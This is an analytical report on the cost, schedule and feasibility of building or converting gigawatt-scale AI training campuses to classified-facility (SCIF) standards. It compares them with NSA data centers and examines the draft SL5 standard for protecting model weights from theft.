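Utah's cost in 2026 dollars also reaches $38 million per megawatt without any computers, so cost per megawatt alone doesn't show whether Amazon's figure includes them. But Amazon describes the investment as "building data centers with advanced compute and networking technologies", which includes the machines. Amazon also builds data centers constantly and would have no reason to pay Utah's price per megawatt for 1.3 gigawatts of data centers without computers.

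Other estimates that include chips are mixed, some higher and some lower. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article on the financial news site Investing.com, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $35 billion, while Nvidia had told investors it costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein said the difference arose because Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive generations of chips. Bernstein's estimate is based on a cost of $5.9 million per rack, including $3.4 million for computing hardware.

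Amazon's price matches the commercial average, but this doesn't show that the company expects to pay no premium for security. The $50 billion is a maximum, an unknown share of the capacity is unclassified, and the 1.3 gigawatts may be site power. If it is, the plan comes to about $46 million per megawatt of IT load, using Epoch's ratio of site power to IT load for large cloud companies.

### Three AI campuses

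Epoch publishes a dated construction history for each large site. The cost column below includes chips.

| Campus | IT power | Estimated cost | Months from land clearing to first operation | Months from land clearing to that power | Multiple of Utah's 65 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW, June 2026 | $35.8 billion | 8 | 15½ | 15 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 910 MW, March 2026 | $34.5 billion | 16 | 25 | 14 |
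| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 618 MW, September 2026 | $23.4 billion | 16 | 27 | 9½ |

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic among its users. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and Oracle's chips at Abilene serve OpenAI. All three sites are still growing. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts that site at 1,037 megawatts from October 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* forecasts 824 megawatts there from November. An undated Epoch AI summary already gives 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, but I keep the lower figure because it has a date and an explanation.

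These are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cost column adds no separate information, because Epoch calculates it by multiplying power by its standard $38 million per megawatt.

Published costs for the New Carlisle campus differ widely. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the cost at $11 billion, less than a third of Epoch's figure. Under Epoch's model, construction alone would cost about $10.9 billion at 910 megawatts, so the $11 billion probably excludes the chips. The match may be partly coincidence, since the article doesn't make clear how many of the 30 planned buildings the money covers.

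The Utah Data Center is the largest classified computing facility with a public figure for IT load. The case that it is a SCIF is stronger than the budget text alone suggests, because Data Center Knowledge reports that the Corps' material for bidders called for building it to that standard. Colossus 2 is about 15 times as large as Utah and 16 times as large as Fort Meade. New Carlisle, at its October size, is about 16 times as large as Utah and 17 times as large as Fort Meade. If Utah's 65 megawatts included cooling, its IT load would be smaller, and Colossus 2 would be 17 to 20 times as large. Classified sites with undisclosed power, such as Amazon's top secret regions, could be bigger than Utah.

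The gap is much smaller per building. New Carlisle's first 16 buildings average 57 megawatts of IT power each, slightly less than the NSA planned for its one building at Fort Meade. Each of Abilene's eight buildings has 103 megawatts. Colossus 2 is the exception. Its third building was still getting a roof in June 2026, so its 946 megawatts seem to be in two buildings. If they share the load evenly, each has about seven times the power of the NSA's Utah data center.

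The commercial sites were also built much faster. The Utah site added about 1.6 megawatts per month between groundbreaking and completion, compared with 23 at Abilene, 36 at New Carlisle and 61 at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 had a head start because SpaceXAI began with an existing building and installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

Build times also depend on how the start is defined. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing in February 2024, while DataCenterNews dates construction to September and reports seven buildings running within seven months. The build time can therefore be given as sixteen months or seven. Epoch also infers many opening dates by adding 150 days to the date the roof was completed.

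The sites differ less in time to first service than in rate of construction. The NSA planned to open Utah's first unit 21 months after groundbreaking, but electrical failures delayed it to 33 months. It planned to open Fort Meade's first module 18 months after construction started. New Carlisle and Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to first service.

Commercial campuses also fall behind schedule. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Fairwater, apparently the same campus, would be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028, though the planned campus may also have grown.

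### What a SCIF adds to the price

The most direct official evidence on the cost of security is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a spreadsheet for preparing early budgets. A planner starts with the cost per square foot of an ordinary office building and adds a percentage for each feature of the SCIF, with separate totals for construction and for security labor. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more in the United States, facing a low or medium threat of technical spying and needing no TEMPEST shielding, the percentages are:

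| Reason for the extra cost | Construction | Security labor |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF of at least 50,000 square feet | 30% | 20% |
| Low or medium technical threat | 0 | 50% |
| Acoustic protection, no shielding | 30% | 10% |
| US labor market | 10% | 0 |
| Total | 70% | 80% |

Such a SCIF costs two and a half times as much as the office. Security monitoring during construction adds more to the cost than the thicker walls do, even at the lowest threat level, where the Corps assumes that a security team observes 9 percent of the work. With a high threat and full shielding, monitoring adds 140 percent of the office's cost and the walls and shielding add 130 percent, so the SCIF costs 3.7 times as much as the office.

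The model adds these percentages to the price of an office, not a data center, which greatly changes the result. The Corps's worked example uses a base of $252.40 per square foot, so a large SCIF without shielding would add about $380 per square foot. For Fort Meade's 70,000 square feet of computer floor, that is $27 million, or 3.5 percent of the estimated construction cost. For all 570,000 square feet, it is $216 million, or 29 percent. The added cost therefore depends more on where the official draws the perimeter than on how thick the walls are. The NSA budgeted $118 million for building enhancements and security, which is between the two estimates.

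The Corps' guidance expired in 2014, and its authors had offices in mind. Current commercial prices tell a similar story about size:

- Adamo Security's *Top factors and applications that increase the price of building a SCIF*, by a company that builds them, recommends budgeting at least $900 per square foot for a room under 200 square feet, and says the price may fall below $300 at 8,000 square feet.
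- Area Development gives an average range of $350 to $1,000.
- Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives around $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones.

Plante Moran, an advisory firm, says builders need cleared labor throughout construction, which is stricter than ODNI's rules for new construction in the United States. If its clients build that way, the firm's prices overstate the cost of meeting those rules.

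At Utah's planned density of 650 watts per square foot, an AI campus with a gigawatt of IT load would need about 1.5 million square feet of computer floor. Enclosing that floor to SCIF standards at $500 to $1,000 per square foot would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. Fort Meade's budget suggests a similar range. Security there was between 7 and 16 percent of construction cost, and the same share of Epoch's $12 billion would be $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion.

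Either way, the premium is about 2 to 5 percent of a $38 billion campus. This estimate is rough because both methods assume, without testing, that the price per square foot holds at this scale. A perimeter around whole buildings would cost more. The premium could also be lower, because AI racks are denser than Utah's and need less floor space, and the contractors' prices cover complete SCIF space, not just the added cost of security.

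Retrofits are harder to price. In a note for landlords, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warns that bringing an existing SCIF up to the new ICD 705 standards may cost more than rebuilding it, because the changes affect the walls and internal structure. The firm gives no figures.

### What waiting costs

None of these guides measures how much time a SCIF adds. The closest public evidence is from Microsoft, which opened its top secret buildings about eight months after finishing them. That period also included approval of the software.

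A delay late in a project could cost more than the security construction itself. Epoch AI spreads the cost of servers over their working lives at 24 percent a year and the cost of buildings at 13 percent. For a gigawatt campus with $26 billion of servers and networks and $12 billion of construction, that comes to about $7.8 billion a year, or $650 million a month, whether or not the machines run. Three months of idle chips would cost as much as the upper estimate for security construction. An owner could avoid most of this by getting each hall approved before the chips arrive, since an empty building costs far less.

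### Security or government procurement

The data cannot cleanly separate the cost of security from the cost of buying through the government. For example, in its *FY 2024 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2023), the NSA requested money to continue an 857,335-square-foot office building at Fort Meade, built entirely to SCIF standards, at $573 per square foot. A separate line for clearances and escorts is $15.4 million, about 2 percent of the estimated $685 million contract cost. For a neighboring records center with operations space, the same line is about 3 percent. The walls, doors and acoustic partitions have no separate line, so the price per square foot includes their cost, and other budgets cover some security equipment.

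The costs of running the project are easier to identify. Contingency, government supervision, the design-build charge and design work during construction add $117 million, or 17 percent, to the contract cost. A private developer would also pay for design and set aside a contingency, so only part of that 17 percent is specific to government projects. The full $117 million is several times the budget line for clearances and escorts.

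The NSA started designing the building in October 2019, finished the design documents in April 2021, and awarded the contract a year later. It planned to start construction in March 2023 and finish three years after that. The 41 months before construction were longer than the 36 allowed for building. Congress supplied the money in yearly installments. Approval of the construction security plan may account for some of the wait, but the budget forms do not show how much.

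Utah and Fort Meade differ from AI campuses in other ways that raise the price per megawatt. Utah had full backup power and Tier 3 redundancy, and it spread its fixed costs over far fewer megawatts. Livermore's upgrade finished on time and under budget, which suggests that neither public procurement nor security has to be slow or expensive, though the project did not include a new secure building.

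A better comparison would be between data centers built by the same company. Amazon's expansion could provide one, because it would include both unclassified GovCloud halls and classified halls, built in the same years with similar equipment. But Amazon has not published separate costs or dates for the two types.

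## Could an AI training campus be accredited?

The NSA designed data centers of 60 to 65 megawatts as SCIFs, and one building at Amazon's New Carlisle campus draws about the same. An official could probably approve the walls, power and cooling of an AI campus in the same way, building by building. No public precedent covers the fast fiber links between such buildings, shielding for AI racks, or the vetting of so much imported equipment.

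A private campus normally holds nothing classified, so agencies also have no legal grounds to sponsor it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a private substitute in which the company's own security chief approves the site. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a scale for protecting model weights that the research organization RAND published in 2024. A company at that level could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

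### A liquid-cooled hall against the rules

A hall with liquid-cooled racks and 125 megawatts of IT load would make up an eighth of a one-gigawatt campus.

| Requirement | Closest public precedent | Outlook for the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | NSA buildings of 570,000 square feet and more, designed as SCIFs | Met at scale |
| Roof | The same buildings, roof designs unpublished | Mitigation plausible |
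| Cooling pipes | Fort Meade, 60 MW | Met at half the load |
| Power lines | Fort Meade, 60 MW | Met at half the load |
| Fiber between halls | None | Nothing known at this speed; mitigation plausible |
| Intrusion sensors | Fort Meade, alarm record unpublished | Mitigation plausible |
| Response time | Military bases and weapons laboratories | Met if the site has its own guards |
| TEMPEST | Fort Meade, extent unclear | Plausible for the building; nothing known for AI racks |
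| Construction workers | Utah and Fort Meade | Met for new buildings |
| Materials | Government sites, screening unpublished | Nothing known |

The walls are the easiest requirement to meet. Large data centers often have concrete walls, which can qualify without modification if they are as strong as the specified ones. If the official accredits a hall as a continuous operation, with staff inside at all hours, NCSC requires only the acoustic drywall wall, with or without security in depth.

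The roof is harder to secure than the walls because it must protect just as well and, in a one-story hall, has several times their area. Commercial roofs are often thin steel deck under insulation and a waterproof membrane, which an intruder could cut with ordinary tools. Builders could pour concrete on the deck or fix steel mesh beneath it, if the designers allow for the weight. Chillers and fans on the roof would add openings, so they belong on the ground, where Livermore planned its new cooling tower.

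Heat can leave the hall in air or in water, and the choice determines how large the openings in the perimeter must be. If air warmed by 12°C carried out 25 of the 125 megawatts, fans would have to move about 1,700 cubic meters a second. At 2.5 meters a second, that airflow would need about 7,400 square feet of openings for intake and the same for exhaust, all protected by bars, grilles or baffles and fitted with inspection ports. NCSC accepts permanent metal baffles no more than six inches apart instead of bars, which would suit a wall of fans. It is simpler to keep the air inside and transfer its heat to chilled water. If the water warms by 10°C, ten 24-inch pipes, including a spare pair, could carry away the full 125 megawatts.

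Pipes don't need bars, though the TEMPEST authority may ask for a non-conducting section or grounding in each. The designers also have to decide whether to put the pumps and heat exchangers that connect the building's water to the liquid in the racks inside or outside the perimeter. Uncleared plumbers can service this equipment if it is outside, but many more pipes then cross the wall than if it is inside, where every plumber needs clearance or an escort.

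Power involves the same tradeoff. At 480 volts, 125 megawatts means about 150,000 amps, or 38 busways of 4,000 amps each. At 34,500 volts, four circuits of 600 amps would be enough, and eight would give full backup. The circuits could all enter through one electrical room, close to the single entry point that the manual recommends. But the transformers would be inside the perimeter, and the people who maintain them would have to work there.

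There is no known precedent for encrypting fiber between buildings at the data rates an AI training campus could need, because chips training one model across several buildings exchange data constantly. If a building holds 60,000 GPUs, each with an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection, and a tenth of that traffic leaves the building, the fiber must carry 4.8 million gigabits per second. Encrypting it would take 12,000 encryptors per building, each handling 400 gigabits per second.

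The alternative is a protected distribution system, a hardened or alarmed cable conduit that government sites use for unencrypted classified traffic. On a fenced campus the cables could run through short tunnels, so an official might well accept this arrangement. However, no agency has publicly described links of anything like this capacity between SCIFs.

Hot exhaust, vibration and moving air may interfere with motion sensors, and NCSC allows very few false alarms. A hall with staff always inside would not need its alarm armed, but if only four technicians were working in one corner of a 200,000-square-foot hall, an official might still want sensors in the empty aisles. Inside the United States, the manual does not call for sensors under raised floors. It requires the intrusion alarm to be separate from water and fire detection, which a liquid-cooled hall would also have. Commercial operators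 rely on cameras to watch people working among the racks, but video can be part of the alarm system only if the official approves it with countermeasures.

Guards can meet the 5-minute response time if they are already on the campus, and a dedicated force of US persons would also count as security in depth. The company would have to pay for that force itself.

TEMPEST requirements are easier to meet on a large site. In open space, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a receiver 500 feet from a rack picks up a hundredth of the power it would at 50 feet. A hall far enough from the edge of the campus may therefore need no shielding. The strength of AI racks' emissions is not public. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS with input from 21 security experts, describes AI hardware as probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic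 or power emissions. Outside researchers have trouble checking this because the designs are proprietary.

Thiergart and colleagues would shield every area that handles protected information and also put the systems that process protected weights in shielded racks. At 125 kilowatts per rack, the hall would have 1,000 racks, each with power cables and coolant hoses passing through its shield. Their draft does not specify how strong the shielding must be. There is no public example of a shielded rack at that power.

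The American rules on construction workers suit a company that needs thousands of electricians, because workers on new buildings generally must be US persons but don't need clearances. The difficulty comes at the end of the project, when suppliers send engineers to start up the cooling and the chips. Some will be foreign nationals, and the construction security plan would have to include extra precautions for each group.

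Materials are the least certain item. NCSC sets detailed rules on buying, shipping and storing building materials for sites abroad, but leaves most of this to the construction security plan for domestic sites. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed, and considers Chinese parts especially risky. Excluding those parts could delay the whole project. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report claiming that China controls the industry that makes most of the generators, transformers and other critical components. Agencies have not made public how strictly they screened such parts at Utah or Fort Meade.

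### A one-gigawatt campus of eight buildings

The cost and delay of accreditation depend on where the official draws the perimeter. The example uses these assumptions:

- The campus has eight identical one-story halls, each with 125 megawatts of IT load.
- Each hall is 400 by 500 feet and 30 feet high, which gives about 625 watts per square foot, close to the density the NSA planned for Utah.
- All heat leaves as water, and power enters at 34,500 volts.
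- Each hall has 36 openings for utilities: ten water pipes, eight power circuits, eight fiber conduits, and ten others for fire mains, drains and controls.
- Each hall has 12 doors, including emergency exits and two for freight.
- An agency has already agreed to be the sponsor.

| | Every hall | Halls with unencrypted weights | One small enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed size | Eight halls, 1,000 MW | Four halls, 500 MW | One room, 5 MW |
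| Length of outer wall | 14,400 feet | 7,200 feet | 360 feet |
| Wall and roof area | 2.0 million sq ft | 1.0 million sq ft | 15,000 sq ft |
| Utility openings | About 290 | About 145 | About 12 |
| Doors | About 96 | About 48 | 3 |
| Months added to a new campus | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | None for the campus; 3 to 6 for the enclave |
| Months to convert a running campus | 25 to 30 | 15 to 20 | None, if the enclave is a new building |

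These months are rough estimates. For a new campus, they include three to six months for the security plan and design reviews that can't overlap with ordinary design work, and two to four months for the final inspection and repairs in the first hall. Microsoft's eight months for its top secret regions also covered software approval, so two to four months for the building alone is plausible.

Later halls should add little delay. Abilene has brought a building into service roughly every two months, so an inspection team that needs one month per hall could keep up. Accrediting four halls instead of eight halves the secure construction but saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes from the first hall. This assumes that the official accepts one design for every hall. If inspectors had new questions about every building, eight halls could take much longer than four.

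Accrediting only the halls with unencrypted weights would still cover the whole campus if a training run used every hall. Stored copies can stay encrypted, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and during training every chip in the run holds some of them. The example accredits only four halls because it assumes that the company confines its protected model to half the campus and uses the rest for smaller models, data preparation and experiments.

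Better chips could change this. If each chip kept its memory closed to the rest of the server, encrypted everything it sent and resisted physical tampering, the weights would be exposed only inside the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want this as an additional layer of protection but find that current products fall short. The memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not claim that their chips resist physical attack. An official therefore could not yet treat the chip as the security boundary.

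The small enclave would be the size of an ordinary SCIF, with a few racks of powerful chips. It could hold the master copies of the weights, the encryption keys and enough computing to test the model. It would also force the company to list its copies of the weights, which may be overdue. *Security*, a talk that FAR.AI published, mentions that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. But the enclave would not protect the weights in the training halls, so a spy would target those instead. It makes sense for a finished model that the company keeps off public servers, or as a first step while the company plans accredited halls.

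### New buildings and old ones

NCSC wants security planning to come before design and contracts. It is too late for that at campuses already running and at most of those under construction.

The best argument for converting existing halls anyway is that the rules govern the SCIF, which can be newer than the building around it. Early planning is only recommended, but the accrediting official must approve a construction security plan before anyone awards the construction contract. A company could empty a hall, write a plan for rebuilding its interior, and then hire the builders once the plan is approved. The old walls could count toward the SCIF's requirements if they are strong enough.

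NCSC also has a procedure for accrediting a finished building as a SCIF if it originally held special access programs. If the building follows the technical specification, an official can accredit it after reviewing its construction records, but may refuse if the records are incomplete or contain waivers. The procedure would not apply directly to a private data hall, which is not a special access facility. But it shows that the government will accept good construction records for a building that was not planned as a SCIF.

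The manual's chapter on domestic sites is also less strict than its chapter on sites abroad that are not under an ambassador's authority. At those foreign sites, a builder who extends a SCIF into uncontrolled space must first strip that space as far as possible, and only Americans with secret or top secret clearances may close up the walls. The domestic chapter has neither rule. A US company with a campus of each kind would find the foreign one much harder to convert.

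IAPS, however, argues that including security features from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft guide to the computing side of AI data centers (Special Publication 800-239), also favors building security in from the beginning. An inspector of an old building cannot know what is inside a closed wall or under a slab, who has copies of the drawings, or which visitors had time alone with the equipment. The chips' past use also matters, because a converted campus would have spent months or years connected to the internet, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive even a disk replacement. El Capitan moved to classified work with most of its original chips, but it had been on an open network for only nine months.

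Downtime may be the stronger objection. The example assumes that crews close two halls at a time for five months each, so converting all eight would take 20 months, plus 5 to 10 months of planning and approval. A quarter of the campus would be idle during those 20 months, equivalent to closing the whole site for five months. At the earlier estimate of $650 million a month for an idle gigawatt campus, the downtime would cost about $3.3 billion, well above the estimated cost of the security construction.

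The NSA's conversion of a former chip plant in San Antonio shows that an agency will convert an industrial building, but crews there did not have to work around a running AI cluster. A company would therefore do better to leave its running halls alone and start with the ones it has not yet equipped. It could bring those up to the specification now and keep records of workers, purchases and everything installed behind the wallboard. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want AI companies to prepare early enough that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They expect slow items, such as facilities and hardware, to need years of notice.

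### No sponsor and nothing classified

ICD 705 covers facilities that hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and the officials who apply it work for agencies that need somewhere to keep SCI. A company that trains a model with its own money has neither SCI nor an agency sponsor. It can't get its weights classified just by asking, because the government neither owns them nor paid for them. A campus could therefore meet every physical requirement and still have no official with the authority to accredit it.

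The most direct way around this is to bring government work to the campus. An agency that wanted its own models trained on SCI could sponsor a hall, whose security would also protect any commercial weights kept there. The company would give up some control. Researchers without the right approvals would need escorts, and the agency could withdraw after a dispute, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Losing a sponsor need not be final, because NCSC lets an official re-accredit a closed SCIF within a year if someone kept it secured to the secret level in the meantime.

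Sponsorship would also help a campus obtain secure hardware. Government contractors can get encryptors that the NSA has certified for classified traffic, and they can use the government's trusted chip suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues list both as useful options if the government cooperates. They are unsure that a company can vet its staff well enough on its own, and suggest that classified contracts or new legal authority might help.

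Congress could remove the need for a contract by passing a law that treats the weights of the most dangerous models like Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it exists. The law would immediately make the campus a classified site. It would also stop the company from selling access to the model in the ordinary way and deny access to many of the people who built it.

A milder law could direct an agency to inspect private AI sites without classifying anything, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects security at commercial nuclear power plants. This seems the better fit, because the public interest is in preventing theft, and classification brings many other rules with it. No agency now has this job. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, and that effort would be a natural place to create such an inspector.

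### A company that accredits itself

The SL5 draft avoids the sponsor problem by changing who decides. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began in March 2025 and drew on security staff from AI companies, data center operators and former government officials. Its preliminary version 0.1 is dated March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues make three substitutions in ICD 705:

- "SL5-protected information", meaning designated models and secrets, takes the place of classified information.
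- The company's chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the Accrediting Official.
- A private scheme of vetting and monitoring takes the place of government clearances.

Everything that can reach the protected information over a network has to sit in a Red Zone, an enclosed area that follows the SCIF construction rules. Training and other work on the weights happens in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated systems inside the network. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and signed, and it must stay within one physical facility. Two enclaves at different sites may not connect directly. A campus-wide training run would therefore need all eight buildings to count as one facility. The draft seems to allow this, since it has rules for connections between buildings.

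Some of the physical rules are stricter than ICD 705's. Red Zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them. Every entrance has a vestibule with interlocking doors to stop anyone from following an employee in. All enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone needs a protected distribution system, even if it is encrypted, whereas a SCIF needs one only for unencrypted traffic. Only staff with the highest private clearance may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must always be present.

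That last rule would be hard to follow in a training hall. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. With 8,000 racks, the campus would need pairs of its most trusted employees on hand at all hours to change parts, or enough of them to escort the technicians who do. Robots or spare capacity could reduce the number of visits, but a company would have to design for them early.

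One advantage of self-approval is that a company could start immediately, without a classified contract or a new law. Its security chief also knows the site, and the company would lose a great deal if someone stole its model. Government accreditation is also less independent than it may appear. The CIA most likely accredited the region it had bought from Amazon, and the NSA probably approves its own buildings.

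But an agency official does not lose revenue when a hall opens late. With $650 million a month at stake, a security chief who found a flaw in a finished campus would face enormous pressure to let it open. IAPS adds that companies tend to underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach falls on the country or on competitors.

The government system also places limits on its officials that the three substitutions do not replace. An Accrediting Official can't approve a waiver alone, and NCSC must be told of every waiver. Other agencies that rely on the accreditation have reason to object if it is careless. Under ICD 705, the site security manager writes the security plan and reports violations to the Accrediting Official. In the SL5 draft, the site security manager may be the approving authority, so the same person could write the plan, inspect the work and accept it.

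Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The current approval shows a company's managers that someone checked the site against a good list, but it gives outsiders, such as a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous model to be trained there, little reason to believe the result. An independent inspector with the power to refuse approval would fix most of this problem without needing classified material.

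NIST (2026) included a talk on "AI705", the task force's overlay on ICD 705 for AI data centers, in the agenda for a workshop on 22 and 23 July. A representative of ODNI, which owns the SCIF rules, gave opening remarks on the first day. ODNI therefore knows that a private version of its rules exists, though its participation is not an endorsement.

### What the walls do not cover

Even a perfect SCIF stops only attackers who come through the building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compares widely used security standards with data centers that train frontier models for a single owner. The think tank finds that the standards remain sound for their intended settings but were not designed for AI training.

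One gap is the traffic inside a training cluster. Conventional security watches data going in and out of a data center, but most of a cluster's traffic moves between its chips, at speeds that ordinary inspection tools cannot handle. Another gap is the management network. Each server has a small separate computer that lets administrators restart it, change its settings and update its firmware remotely, and an attacker who controls those computers could take over the cluster without entering the building. Checkpoints are a third gap, because the snapshots that operators save regularly so that a long run can recover from a failure are also portable copies of the model.

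Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST covers much of the same material and adds insiders, tampered software, and AI agents that act inside the system with an employee's access. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, its power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a separate effort, so it doesn't help in deciding whether a hall could be a SCIF. Guo and Tomlinson also report that AI data center security still lacks established standards. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

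Proposals differ on how much a company can monitor. Guo and Tomlinson want automated, real-time logging wherever data is handled. They also want to monitor communication between processes inside the cluster, though they admit that its speed makes this very difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that some of the usual monitoring is feasible, and notes that networks between chips lack the points where a company would inspect traffic. Thiergart and colleagues rely less on monitoring and more on allowing only approved code near the weights and physically limiting how fast data can leave.

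The bandwidth limit works because weights are large. IAPS describes them as terabytes in size, too big to memorize and hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Copying out a 2-terabyte model through a connection that hardware caps at 10 megabits a second would take about 19 days, even if the thief had the whole connection and nobody noticed. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about half a year.

A public chatbot could not operate under such a cap. A million simultaneous users, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes a token, would need 200 megabytes a second. An attacker who could use all of that bandwidth could copy out the weights in under three hours. The cap therefore suits a campus that uses its models for internal research, which is the main case the SL5 draft addresses, but not one that also serves customers.

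RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of site for running finished models. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities split into strictly separate parts, with data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that the most critical components behave as designed. RAND claims that builders could start now with proven technology, whereas Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029 and depend on chip features that vendors do not yet offer.

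Both could be right, because the RAND design has to support less activity. Its software stays fixed, its connections are few, and hardly anyone may enter. Those limits would make a training campus much slower, because researchers change training code constantly and failed parts need replacing all day. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a good template for the small enclave in the example, but a thief could steal the weights earlier, while the model is being trained.

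Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centers in different places with dedicated fiber to train one model, and they list interception of such links as a threat. Thiergart and colleagues would instead forbid direct network links between enclaves at separate sites and move large transfers on encrypted drives. They accept that this may make training across sites infeasible. A company that followed them would need to fit each run on a single campus, which would make the campus even larger and harder to accredit.

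A building also can't settle staff clearances or the disposal of failed hardware, or protect the knowledge in people's heads. A researcher can't memorize a model's weights but can easily remember the method that made it better than its rivals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that protecting such methods may mean restricting remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures could need government support and years of preparation.
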